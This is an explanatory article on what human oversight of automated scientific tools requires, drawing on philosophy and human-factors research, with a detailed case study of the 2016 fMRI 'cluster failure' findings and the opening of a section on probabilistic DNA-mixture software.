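# Human oversight of automated scientific tools: what it requires and who should hold it

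## Automated scientific tools and what it means to oversee them

An automated scientific tool is an instrument, a computer program or an AI system that turns a sample or raw data into a scientific result with little human judgement in between. Hospitals, police laboratories and research groups use such tools every day. A real-time PCR machine takes a prepared swab and reports whether it contains the DNA of a particular bacterium. It uses the polymerase chain reaction to copy a chosen stretch of DNA repeatedly, and measures a fluorescent signal that rises with the number of copies. A fingerprint search system compares a mark from a crime scene with a database of stored prints and returns the nearest candidates. Image software analyses a CT scan of the head, highlights regions that may show bleeding and gives the scan a probability score. The practitioner is the scientist, analyst or technician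 who uses the tool and reports its results.

Overseeing an automated scientific tool means understanding it well enough to judge its results and having the power to reject them or stop the tool. A technician who can see that a reading is wrong but has to report it anyway is not overseeing the machine, and neither is a director who can switch it off but can't tell a good reading from a bad one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of oversight for AI systems on a similar pair, monitoring and intervening, and adds that an organisation has to assign the job deliberately because having a qualified person present is not enough.

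### Validating a method, checking it locally, reviewing a result

When a laboratory says it "checks" a tool, it may mean any of three jobs, and doing one well does not replace the others.

Validation tests how well a method works, and over what range of samples. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, by the forensic scientists Swofford and Champod (2021), describes what this requires. Testers run the tool on samples whose true answers they already know and which resemble real casework in type, quality and condition. If the tool learned from data, the test samples must be ones it did not learn from. The tests yield figures such as sensitivity (the share of actual positives that the tool detects) and specificity (the share of actual negatives that it correctly rules out), along with the uncertainty in those figures. They also establish the validated range, meaning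 the kinds of sample or data on which the tool has been shown to work. Swofford and Champod complain that people ask whether a method is "fit for purpose" without first saying what the purpose is.

Verification, which forensic laboratories often call internal validation, is done in the laboratory that will use the tool. Because the developer obtained its figures with its own staff and under its own conditions, the laboratory has to show that they also hold for its staff and protocols.

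Oversight also includes reviewing individual results before deciding whether to report them. The reviewer checks whether the sample falls within the validated range, whether the run went as it should, and whether the result fits the other evidence. This can catch a swapped tube or a badly degraded sample, but it is poor at catching a tool that is slightly wrong every time, because each result looks normal on its own. Only tests against known answers reveal that error. A validation study, however good, cannot show whether someone contaminated a particular sample.

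Swofford and Champod add two safeguards: a competency test that each user must pass before working with the tool, and monitoring for as long as the tool is in use. The monitoring includes retesting the software, since a software or hardware change can alter how it runs.

### Why presence in the loop is not enough

Much of the discussion of AI safeguards relies on the phrase "human in the loop", which covers very different arrangements. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies them using the oracle machine from the theory of computation, a program that can pause, query an outside source and continue with the answer. The human serves as the oracle, and the categories depend on how many queries have answers that could change the output. In trivial monitoring there are no such queries, and the human can only let the program finish or stop it. In an endpoint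 action there is exactly one, at the end. In involved interaction the program may make more than one, with no limit fixed in advance.

Their example is a route planner. A driver might receive one route and take it or ignore it. She might choose among the fastest, the most economical and the most reliable. Or she might type that she wants to visit her sibling, answer questions about dates and luggage, and be advised to go by train. By this measure, a laboratory manager who can only release or withhold a finished result is doing trivial monitoring, however senior she is. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives the human more chances to catch a problem, but they also argue that set-ups that make the process easier to explain make it harder to say who is responsible for the outcome.

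Even a person with a real decision to make may contribute nothing to it. In *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence*, Osborne, a human-factors researcher at New Zealand's public forensic institute, gives everyday examples: a scientist approves an output without fully understanding it, a polished summary sways a reviewer, or a manager takes a tool's sophistication as a sign of its reliability. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes a Polish case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade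 overrides.

There is evidence that automated tools are often better than people. Swofford and Champod describe a meta-analysis of 136 studies, published in 2000, in which formal prediction rules were on average about 10% more accurate than expert judgement, across fields from medicine to parole. An overseer who overrides such a rule whenever her instinct differs will usually make things worse. This counts against the popular idea of oversight in which an expert redoes the tool's work by eye and trusts her own answer. It doesn't show that active oversight is harmful in general, because the studies only compared two ways of making the same prediction. They did not test who would notice a case unlike anything the rule's makers had considered, and noticing such cases is most of an overseer's job.

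### Tracking and tracing

In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, the philosopher Ratti (2026) describes having a scientific method under control as epistemic control, meaning control over the method as a source of knowledge. He adapts the idea from an account that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first developed for autonomous weapons, and gives it two conditions.

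The tracking condition holds when a method conforms to the standards its discipline accepts and someone can establish that it does. Ratti's example is the polymerase chain reaction. Heat separates the two strands of the DNA (denaturation), cooling lets short starter sequences attach on either side of the target (annealing), an enzyme builds new strands from there (elongation), and the instrument detects the product. Tracking holds if each step conforms to the biological community's current benchmarks.

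The tracing condition holds when at least one scientist can explain how the outcome came about in terms their field accepts. For the same reaction, this means someone can trace the final reading back through the steps and explain why they produced it.

Either condition can be met without the other. A clinic that runs a commercial kit exactly by the approved protocol has tracking, but it lacks tracing if nobody on the staff can explain an odd curve. A researcher who fully understands a home-made reaction that meets no accepted standard has tracing without tracking. Ratti treats both conditions as matters of degree, so control grows as they do. He also notes that control does not guarantee success, since a method may be easy to follow and still turn out to be bad, though control makes it more likely that someone will notice.

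### Humphreys on opacity, and Ratti's reply

The late philosopher of science Paul Humphreys thought that machine learning, in which a program derives its own model from data, could take this control away. Ratti reconstructs the argument from papers of 2011 to 2021. Instruments have long replaced the senses, but science remained a human activity because scientists could translate what the instruments did back into their own concepts. On Humphreys' account, this translation can fail with deep neural networks. People build the hardware and choose the architecture, but the computer constructs the internal representations, so there is now a second point of view on nature that humans may be unable to share.

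His reason is opacity. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to someone who, by nature, cannot know everything about it that bears on its reliability as knowledge. In an ordinary scientific model, one variable usually stands for one thing in the world. In a deep network, many nodes together represent a feature, and each node helps represent many features. In psychiatric brain imaging, for example, a psychiatrist who helps build a classifier by hand will pick out quantities her colleagues can discuss, such as the thickness of the cortex. A network that builds its own features computes weighted sums of neighbouring pixels, and the resulting quantities may correspond to nothing psychiatry has a name for. Tracking fails if nobody can say what the model represents, and tracing fails if nobody can say how the representation arose.

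Ratti accepts much of this but disputes how far it applies. In cancer genomics, he and a co-author had already argued that biologists cannot turn a large machine-learning model into a mechanistic explanation, an account of which parts of the cell do what and in what order. The best models use so many features that their size alone prevents it. Biologists also want to sort tumours into molecular types, and a model's opacity does not prevent this, because they can compare its classes with clinical and laboratory measurements and see whether the classes are stable and coherent.

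His other reply is that the internal representation is only one part of the tool, and people shape the rest. They define the problem, select the data and decide what counts as good performance. That last decision is less technical than it sounds. Precision, P, is the share of the tool's positive calls that are correct; recall, R, is the share of real positives that it finds. A common score combines them as

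F = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

where the designer picks β. Suppose one tumour classifier has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and a rival has the two figures the other way round. With β = 1 they tie at 0.72. With β = 2, which favours recall, the second wins by 0.82 to 0.64, and with β = 0.5 the first wins by the same margin. Which tool is "better" depends on whether its makers fear a missed tumour more than a false alarm, and a human being has to settle that.

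These replies are good but don't quite cover what a laboratory needs. Comparing classes with independent measurements works only where such measurements exist, and people often adopt a tool because they have no other way to measure something. Ratti also argues mainly about tracking. For lack of space, he leaves out the opacity of how a network builds its representations, and says the argument there is analogous. That is open to doubt, because agreement with a clinical test shows that an answer is right but not how the network reached it. The people who chose β may also work for a vendor the practitioner has never spoken to. Ratti requires only that some scientists be able to trace the method, so a tool can meet his conditions even if the person using it cannot trace the method.

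He ends by conceding that machine learning influences the standards by which scientists judge it. Because it is better suited to prediction than explanation, a field that adopts it drifts towards questions of prediction. He concludes that human control over such science can only be partial.

### What an overseer needs

Ratti's conditions describe a method and the community around it. The individual at the bench needs something more personal, and Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, have the most precise account of it. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person must have in order to do that reliably. They arrive at four conditions:

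- Causal power: the person can make a difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives only what they call a pseudo-option.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would do. The knowledge need not be complete.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Work so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering takes this away.
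- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

The last condition can fail in practice, as it did in Robodebt, an example the EDPS cites. Between 2016 and 2019, this Australian scheme matched tax records against welfare claims and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and could override them, but management set targets that rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees processed notices without a proper review. This could happen without malice, because employees were doing what their employer measured. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concludes that designers cannot prevent bad intentions but can make good ones more likely by making the work motivating and giving the overseer a sense that it matters.

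Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. If so, a person who lacks one of them is the wrong person to blame, whatever their formal role. They do not claim that theirs is the only workable account, and an account centred on accuracy or public trust instead of risk might list different conditions.

Osborne's list for forensic laboratories came from practice and is blunter. People need the capability, authority, time, training and information to challenge the tool. Most of this maps onto the four conditions: authority is a kind of causal power, and capability, training and information all contribute to epistemic access. Time is a useful addition, because even an expert reviewer with full authority will approve results without proper scrutiny if she has too many to review. Osborne's list has no counterpart to fitting intentions,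 perhaps because she takes the good faith of forensic scientists for granted, but Robodebt suggests that good faith should not be assumed. She also offers a test that any laboratory could use immediately, which is whether the reviewer can explain what the tool did, recognise when it might be wrong, and describe how it influenced her own thinking.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways monitoring can fail: the sign of a problem may be missing from what the overseer receives, she may overlook it, or she may see it and misread it. With the CT software, a hospital might never log the cases where the radiologist disagreed. It might log them on a screen nobody opens, or someone might open the screen and attribute a run of errors to chance. Each failure needs a different fix, and more training would help with only some of them.

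### The ironies of automation

These conditions were hard to meet before AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) studied industrial process control, with some examples from aircraft flight decks. She argued that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, yet leave that operator the tasks they could not automate, mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

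Operators do both jobs badly. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again. Yet she has to take over when something unusual is happening and she needs more skill than normal. Vigilance experiments had also shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. A deeper problem is that if the plant installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, using more information at greater speed, she cannot check those decisions as they happen. She can judge only whether they look acceptable, and Bainbridge called monitoring them an impossible task.

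Laboratories avoid part of this problem. An analyst seldom has only seconds to act, and she can repeat a run or try a second method, so the half-hour limit matters less than in a control room, unless she is paging through hundreds of near-identical results. But the point about skill applies in full. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation of plants would have no such operators. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight as AI lands* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) makes the same argument about self-driving laboratories, where software plans the experiments and robots carry them out. Young researchers there may never learn how a pipette feels when something is off, or when to distrust a clean-looking result. This is a prediction in an opinion article, but it describes deskilling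 well, the loss of the skill needed to check a tool because the tool now does the work. Deskilling usually occurs alongside automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite contrary evidence, which experimenters have measured in several kinds of reviewers.

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. In a laboratory, analysts could routinely work some samples manually. She also saw that if a human must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to reach them by methods and at a pace that a human can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. Meeting Ratti's tracing condition may involve the same loss of efficiency. Bainbridge also thought that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need help, might require the greatest spending on training.

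Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, extended the argument to AI in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). She explains her five ironies for general readers in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*. AI is less intelligent than it appears, because it relies on statistical patterns and performs poorly outside its training data. People struggle to understand it, especially when it keeps changing. They also struggle to make up for its limits, because their attention drifts while it works well. The more capable it becomes, the harder its biases are to spot. The more general and fluent it is, the harder it is to know when to believe it, because its errors are mixed in with correct statements.

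Endsley's first irony will become outdated soonest as systems improve, but the case for oversight does not depend on it. The fourth irony becomes stronger as systems improve, because a very good tool's mistakes are rare and look like its successes, so practitioners cannot learn to expect them as they do a crude tool's mistakes.

### How far a conclusion rests on the tool

How much all this matters in a given laboratory depends on how much of the conclusion comes from the tool. Swofford and Champod offer a scale for rating the tool's share, modelled on the car industry's levels of driving automation and written for fingerprints and similar pattern evidence.

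| Level | Name | What the human does | What the algorithm does | What settles a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No algorithm | Forms the opinion | Nothing, beyond searching and storing | Does not arise |
| 1 | Algorithm assistance | Forms the opinion | Optional check afterwards | The expert's discretion |
| 2 | Algorithm quality control | Forms the opinion | Required check afterwards | Written procedures |
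| 3 | Algorithm informed evaluation | Forms an opinion with the output in hand | Informs the opinion beforehand | Written procedures |
| 4 | Algorithm dominated evaluation | Checks that the algorithm suits the case and runs correctly | Provides the conclusion | Written procedures |
| 5 | Algorithm only | Nothing | Provides the conclusion | Does not arise |

The important step is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the expert commits to a judgment before she sees the algorithm's output, so a disagreement between the two is informative. From Level 3 on, she sees the output first, and her agreement is a weaker check because automation bias may have produced it. Level 1 has the opposite weakness, since nothing stops the expert from ignoring the algorithm whenever it contradicts her.

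Swofford and Champod meant the scale partly as a path for sceptical practitioners, who could start low and move up as they gained experience. That path is not available with software that interprets complex mixtures of DNA. It extracts information that an unaided analyst could hardly get, so its output is the sole basis of the finding from the start. The scale also measures only how much a finding depends on the tool. A laboratory at Level 4 with well-trained staff may oversee its tool better than one at Level 2 where the required check has become a formality. But at Level 4 the analyst no longer has an independent opinion to compare with the result, so oversight depends entirely on her knowing when the tool does not suit the case.

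### Five questions to ask of any tool

An investigator can largely determine whether anyone was really overseeing a tool by asking where it came from, what it assumes, how it reaches a result, who could stop it, and who answered for it. These five questions apply equally to a statistics package for brain scans and an AI agent that runs a whole analysis.

A tool's origins are who made it, why, and what data or samples they used to build and test it. Ratti mentions image classifiers that appear to recognise cancer but are actually responding to non-medical information in the image files, which specialists call a shortcut. If, say, most of the cancer images came from one hospital and its scanner stamped a mark in the corner, the classifier could score very well by detecting the mark. A reviewer looking at individual results would see correct answers, but someone who knew where the images came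 from would have a reason to test the tool on scans from elsewhere.

Assumptions are what must be true of the sample or data for the result to be right. The simplest way to calculate the starting quantity of DNA from a PCR signal assumes that the DNA doubles in every cycle. After 30 cycles, one molecule would become 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. But substances in soil or blood can slow the enzyme that copies the DNA. If each cycle multiplies the DNA by 1.9 instead of 2, the total is about 230 million, and an analyst who assumes perfect doubling will report about a fifth of the true starting quantity, even though the instrument worked correctly.

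The method is the steps the tool takes to get from input to result. The CT software scores each scan, and a hospital that wants alerts must also set the threshold above which the software raises one. With a threshold of 0.5, a scan that scores 0.45 is treated as clear, but with a threshold of 0.4 the same scan goes to the front of the queue. A radiologist who does not know that there is a threshold, or does not know who set it, will mistake the absence of an alert for a finding about the patient.

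Stop authority is the recognised power to halt the tool or withhold its results. It differs from the physical ability to switch the tool off, which anyone might have. The EDPS observes that operators can use this authority only if they do not fear consequences from their employer, so it is worth asking whether anyone has used it and what happened to them.

The accountable person is the named individual who answers for a tool's results. Several people may share the work of oversight, but the accountable person must have had the power and knowledge to act. Chiodo and colleagues cite Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame for a system she did not control. An analyst who signs a report that her manager would not let her withhold is in that position.

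## Brain-imaging software whose statistical assumptions went unchecked

Researchers use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, to see which parts of the brain respond to a task. The signal is small and noisy, so the findings depend on statistical software. Most laboratories use one of three packages: SPM, from University College London; FSL, from the University of Oxford; and AFNI, from the US National Institute of Mental Health. In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson showed that a popular way of using these packages reported nonexistent brain activity far more often than it should have. The theory behind the method had been in print for over twenty years. Specialists already knew one of its weak points, but the settings many users chose suggest that they were unaware of it.

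### How the packages find an active patch

The software divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and runs a separate statistical test on each. At a resolution of three millimetres there are roughly 50,000 voxels, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a signal at least as strong as the one observed if the voxel were not responding. With 50,000 tests, a cut-off of p = 0.05 would mark about 2,500 voxels by chance, and even p = 0.001 would mark about 50. The traditional correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the cut-off to one in a million, and few real effects are strong enough to meet it.

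Cluster inference gets round this by testing patches instead of single voxels, because chance is less likely to light up a large patch than an isolated point. The steps are:

1. The package blurs each person's images slightly and runs its test at every voxel.
2. It discards every voxel whose p-value is above the cluster-defining threshold, usually 0.01 or 0.001.
3. It joins the surviving neighbours into clusters.
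4. It works out a size limit, chosen so that pure noise would produce a cluster that big anywhere in the brain in only 5% of studies.
5. It reports the clusters that exceed the limit.

The 5% is the familywise error rate, the chance that a study with no real effect reports at least one finding. The software can keep to that rate only if its size limit for clusters is right. The more the noise in neighbouring voxels rises and falls together, the larger chance clusters will be, and the higher the limit must be.

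SPM and FSL calculate the limit from random field theory, a branch of mathematics about smooth random surfaces. AFNI's program 3dClustSim simulates it: the program fills a grid with random numbers, smooths them, applies the threshold, records the sizes of the clusters and repeats this many times. Both approaches assumed that noise is equally smooth all over the brain, and that the correlation between two points a distance r apart follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve,

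f(r) = exp(−r² ÷ 2b²)

where b sets the width. Random field theory also requires a high cluster-defining threshold, meaning a small p-value, because its formulas are approximations that fail at low ones.

### Three million analyses of nothing

Developers had tested these methods mainly on simulated noise, because scanning is expensive and nobody knows the true answer for an ordinary scan. Shared data made a better test possible. In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) ran 3 million group analyses on scans of 499 healthy people at rest.

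*Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015) had described the procedure a year earlier, on a smaller scale. The researchers invented task timings that the volunteers had never followed, such as ten seconds of activity alternating with ten of rest. They then drew 20 or 40 people at random and used each package to test whether the group responded to the invented task, or whether one half of the group responded differently from the other. They ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and counted the runs that reported at least one significant cluster. A method that worked as its users assumed would report one in about 5% of runs.

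The voxel-by-voxel tests passed and were often conservative, but the cluster tests mostly failed. In *FMRI Clustering in AFNI*, AFNI's developers Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017) later summarised all the published results. At a threshold of 0.01, most methods had error rates of 15% to 40%, and at 0.001 most had 5% to 15%. One FSL option, FLAME1, did much better and often stayed below 5%.

The most widely quoted false-positive rate, 70%, is genuine, but it comes from a single combination of settings. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2017), in *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al*, traced it to an FSL analysis of 40 people from the Oulu scans, at a threshold of 0.01 and with only 4 mm of blurring. They agreed that quoting the highest rate had given too pessimistic a view. The rate is the chance that a study will report an effect when none exists. As Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream*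 (2016) pointed out, it does not mean that 70% of published findings are false. That share depends on how many of the effects researchers studied were real.

### Why the looser threshold failed, and what permutation gets right

With a threshold of 0.01, ten times as many noise voxels survive as with 0.001, and they join into wide clusters. Whether chance could produce a wide cluster depends on how noise behaves over long distances, and that is where the bell-shaped curve is most wrong. Eklund and colleagues measured the correlation and found that it follows the curve at short range and then lingers. Cox and colleagues fitted it with an extra term that dies away more slowly:

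h(r) = a × exp(−r² ÷ 2b²) + (1 − a) × exp(−r ÷ c)

Suppose b is 4 mm, a is 0.5 and c is 10 mm. For points 20 mm apart, the Gaussian curve gives a correlation of about four in a million, while the second formula gives about 0.07. A package using the Gaussian curve will therefore underestimate the size of chance clusters and set its size limit too low. With a threshold of 0.001, the clusters are small, so short-range correlation matters most and the error does less harm.

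The other assumption also failed, because noise was smoother in some regions than in others. False clusters were most common where it was smoothest, especially in the posterior cingulate, an area towards the back of the brain's midline. A single size limit for the whole brain was too lenient in these regions.

A permutation test avoids both assumptions by calculating its cluster-size limit from the scans. To compare two groups, the program shuffles people between the groups thousands of times, repeats the analysis after each shuffle and records the largest cluster. Shuffling removes any real difference between the groups but leaves the noise, including its long-range correlation, unchanged. In one comparison of two groups of ten, AFNI's size limit was about a fifth of the permutation test's, and its error rate was about 30%, compared with 5% for the permutation test.

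Permutation worked in every comparison of two groups but sometimes failed when testing whether a single group responded at all. With no second group to swap people with, the program randomly flips the sign of each person's result, which is valid only if errors are symmetrical around zero. Cox and colleagues noted that permutation's worst false-positive rate was 40%. In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), a follow-up to their original paper, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols traced the problem. They mapped the false clusters and found many beside a large vein that runs along the top of the head, where the signal happened to match the invented timings in one person after another. Removing such artefacts with a noise-cleaning program, and testing for decreases as well as increases, brought the rate down to about 5%. For the Oulu scans, this worked only after they retrained the program on Oulu examples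 they had labelled by hand.

### The error in AFNI's simulation

AFNI did worse than the other two packages in some of the tests. With one set of scans, its error rate was 23% to 31%, while SPM's was 13% to 20%. Eklund and colleagues looked for the reason in 3dClustSim and found a 15-year-old mistake. The program smoothed its random numbers as if there were zeros beyond the edge of the grid, which reduced the noise near the boundary. It then rescaled the result without properly allowing for this, so the size limits were slightly too small.

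AFNI's developers corrected the program in May 2015, while Eklund and colleagues were still preparing their first paper. In Eklund and colleagues' example, the correction lowered the error rate from 31.0% to 27.1% at a threshold of 0.01, and from 11.5% to 8.6% at 0.001. Cox and colleagues reran part of the study and found a similarly modest effect of at most about five percentage points. The mistake explains little of the excess, most of which came from the assumptions.

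The press coverage gave a different impression. The Register (2016) gave the 15-year-old bug as its example of what had gone wrong, and compared the finding to "making a bonfire of thousands of scientific papers". A bug is simpler to explain than a badly shaped curve, and easier to fix because someone can find the line of code and change it.

Even so, practitioners may learn little from the correction. AFNI's developers graded it "MINOR" in their public change log, wrote that it eliminated edge effects and thanked Eklund and Nichols. They did not mention false positives, so a researcher who read the entry would have had no reason to recheck a finished study. Cox and colleagues defend the log as part of what makes fMRI analysis reproducible, and outsiders can use it to date the correction exactly. Eklund and colleagues add that they could never have found the mistake if AFNI's code had been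 closed.

### From 40,000 studies to a few thousand

*Cluster failure* originally claimed to "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies", which was roughly the whole literature. Nichols withdrew the number within days and explained why in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), writing that "there is one number I regret: 40,000". He replaced it with a rough estimate built from earlier surveys of the field:

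- About 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data, and 59% of those corrected for the number of tests.
- Of the papers that corrected, 79% used cluster inference. That makes 40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79, or about 15,000 papers.
- About 24% of these used a threshold of 0.01 or looser, which leaves about 3,500.

The journal *PNAS* at first declined to print a correction, on the grounds that it changed an interpretation and not a fact. It later agreed, and *Correction for "Cluster failure"* limited the claim to "a number of fMRI studies" and to weakly significant results. In 2018, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson gave a new estimate of about 2,500 studies out of 23,000.

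Nichols also calculated that some 13,000 papers had made no correction for multiple tests, a larger group that had attracted fewer headlines. Others relied on a rule of thumb that counted any cluster of ten voxels as real. In the 2015 tests, this rule produced at least one false cluster in 50% to 90% of runs with nearly every method. Cox and colleagues, who had never endorsed the rule, traced it to a calculation for one group of 32 people with voxels of 3.5 × 3.5 × 5 mm. Researchers had applied it far outside the conditions it was validated for because it was easy to remember. In images with 2 mm voxels, for example, ten voxels take up only as much space as 1.3 of the original ones.

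None of this settles whether a particular old paper is wrong. Eklund and colleagues advise great scepticism towards clusters that only just passed at a threshold of 0.01, but think that large clusters with very small p-values could survive a new analysis. Their results suggest that the p-value has to be extremely small. In 18,000 null analyses with FSL at a threshold of 0.001, clusters that passed at the 1% level were 69% as common as clusters that passed at the 5% level, when they should have been 20% as common.

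### What the developers replied

In *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, SPM's developers, Flandin and Friston (2016), read the results as an endorsement of random field theory. They argued that cluster inference had failed only at low thresholds, and that this failure was "well known", since the theory was never claimed to work there. They also objected that the test gave every volunteer the same invented timings, so anything that happened at the same moment in every scan, such as the scanner settling down, would look like a response. When they compared two groups at a threshold of 0.001, the error rates were acceptable.

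Eklund and colleagues answered the objection in 2018 by testing new timings, including one set that varied randomly from person to person. The error rates were, if anything, higher. The SPM developers were still partly right, because the vein artefact shows that some "false" responses came from a real and repeated signal. But a practitioner would still have reported a blood vessel as brain activity.

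Their stronger point was about the threshold, and it helped SPM's users more than FSL's. The default threshold was 0.001 in SPM and 0.01 in FSL, and AFNI had no default. Nichols published a breakdown of 480 papers, mostly from 2010 and 2011, by package and threshold. The last column of this table adds up his counts.

| Package | Default threshold | Papers in the sample | Papers using 0.01 or looser |
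|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 0.001 | 298 | 28 (9%) |
| FSL | 0.01 | 68 | 53 (78%) |
| AFNI | None | 57 | 18 (32%) |

FSL's users were probably no more careless than SPM's. Most people in both groups appear to have kept their software's default statistical threshold, so whoever chose the defaults also determined the error rate for much of the field.

AFNI's developers, Cox and colleagues, objected mainly to how Eklund and colleagues presented their results. Eklund and colleagues had summarized the software packages by the worst result from more than 3,000 combinations, but their own preferred method by its typical performance. Cox and colleagues also denied that AFNI was particularly bad, and their summary of all the results supports them. But they accepted that the assumption of a bell-shaped curve was wrong, and they changed the software.

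### What changed, and where things stand

AFNI gained the longer-tailed noise model, which lowered the error rates but left some above 5%, and a permutation option, which kept them close to 5% throughout. All three packages then supported permutation for group studies, SPM through an add-on. Cox and colleagues now recommend permutation for simple designs and, where it is impractical, the new noise model with a threshold of 0.001 or 0.002. They warn that permutation can be slow and awkward for complicated designs, but Eklund and colleagues say it suits almost any regression model with independent errors.

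In August 2026 the documentation for FSL's *Cluster* tool still gave the old method, Gaussian random field theory, as the way to turn cluster sizes into p-values. The stricter threshold seems to have become normal, though the evidence is slight. A thread title from July 2024 on Neurostars, a forum for users of such software, describes a threshold of Z > 3.1 (equivalent to p = 0.001) as "standard". The thread is about a cluster that passed the standard test but failed under threshold-free cluster enhancement, which needs no cluster-defining threshold. Researchers still get different answers from the same scans and have to decide which to believe.

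### What a user needed to know, and who was responsible

Reviewing individual results would not have exposed the problem, and before other groups shared their resting scans, a single laboratory could not easily have repeated the test on hundreds of them. But a practitioner could have become suspicious without mastering random field theory. She only needed to know that the threshold was a choice, that the theory was unreliable at 0.01, and that she could run a permutation test on the same data. Eklund and colleagues did this with scans from an experiment in which people processed words and objects. One cluster had a p-value of 0.018 by FSL's usual method and 0.249 by a permutation test, which FSL could also run.

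Advice on the threshold was available too. Woo, Krishnan and Wager (2014), in *Cluster-extent based thresholding in fMRI analyses*, recommended 0.001 as the default threshold two years before *Cluster failure* appeared. An undated message to FSL's mailing list, which the YNiC imaging centre in York passed on to its users, told a researcher that work from 2003 onwards had found 0.01 unstable. In Ratti's terms, specialists could trace the method, but that didn't help a psychologist who had accepted the default.

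Some users may not have wanted to know whether the software's assumptions held. In a post on Stanford's reproducibility site, one contributor was disturbed to see more and more papers that did most of their analysis in FSL or SPM and then switched to AFNI for the final correction, and suggested that AFNI's low size limits made it attractive. Cox and colleagues would dispute that AFNI was generally more lenient, but a laboratory that changes tools for one step ought to be able to give a reason other than the result.

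The developers bear the most responsibility for the defaults because, unlike typical users, they understood the theory and could change the software. Flandin and Friston's remark that the failure was well known defends the mathematics, but it is equally a criticism of the developers, since a limitation that experts know about should be reflected in the software's settings as well as in methods journals. But developers never saw the individual studies and could not withdraw their results.

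The head of the research group approved the analysis and put her name to the paper, so she comes closest to being accountable in this case. Sterz and colleagues would excuse her to the extent that she lacked the knowledge to judge the tool, which was a reasonable excuse in 2005 but a weak one after 2016. Peer reviewers were a poor safeguard. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a count in which 41% of 241 papers from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction. Reviewers who accepted those papers were unlikely to question the assumptions behind a correction when one was reported.

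No one was in charge of the shared software as a whole, and the people who exposed the problem had no authority over it. In an earlier study of 1,484 resting scans, Eklund and colleagues had found false-positive rates of up to 70% in SPM's analysis of single subjects. Discover's *Cluster Failure* notes that such results drew wide attention only when they appeared in a prominent journal alongside the claim about 40,000 studies. That claim, which Eklund and colleagues had to retract, probably did more to change practice than their earlier, more careful papers.

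Eklund and colleagues say that an affected study can be judged only by reanalysing its scans or applying a new threshold to its complete statistical map. Most groups had archived neither, so most of the older work can no longer be checked. Nichols called it "shameful" that after 25 years the field still published only pictures and tables of peaks, and he began pressing journal editors to make sharing the full maps standard.

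## Software that interprets mixed DNA samples

Eklund and colleagues found the fault in AFNI because anyone could read its code. Two programs that interpret mixed DNA for criminal courts, STRmix and TrueAllele, are commercial products, and defendants have had to ask judges for permission to inspect them. Both use probabilistic genotyping, which means they calculate how well different combinations of people would explain a DNA sample.

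John Buckleton and Jo-Anne Bright of ESR (now PHF Science), a New Zealand government research institute, developed STRmix with Duncan Taylor of Forensic Science South Australia. The institute owns the company that sells the program. The company claims that STRmix has been used in more than 700,000 criminal cases since 2012 (STRmix, 2026). According to its *North Louisiana Crime Lab Joins 98 Other U.S. Forensic Labs in Using STRmix* (2026), 99 American laboratories now use the program. TrueAllele comes from Cybergenetics, a private Pittsburgh firm that Mark Perlin co-founded. The firm also runs the program on data that police and prosecutors send.

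### Why a mixture is hard to read

Forensic DNA tests examine fixed places on the chromosomes, called loci, where a short sequence of DNA repeats. Each person has two versions of every locus, called alleles, one from each parent. Alleles differ in the number of repeats. The laboratory copies the loci with the polymerase chain reaction, and an instrument sorts the copies by length and plots them as peaks. One person produces at most two peaks at a locus, so an analyst can often compare a single-person sample with a suspect by eye.

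A swab from a gun may hold DNA from several people who touched it. Three peaks at one locus could mean that one person left two alleles and another left one, or that three people left one each. New Jersey's Appellate Division, in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), lists other difficulties. People share alleles, so their peaks coincide. They leave different amounts of DNA, so their peaks differ in height. The copying reaction also produces small false peaks, called stutter, beside the real ones, and these can hide an allele or look like one. When there is very little DNA, a real allele may fail to appear (drop-out) or a stray fragment may add one (drop-in). Often nobody can be certain how many people contributed.

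### The likelihood ratio

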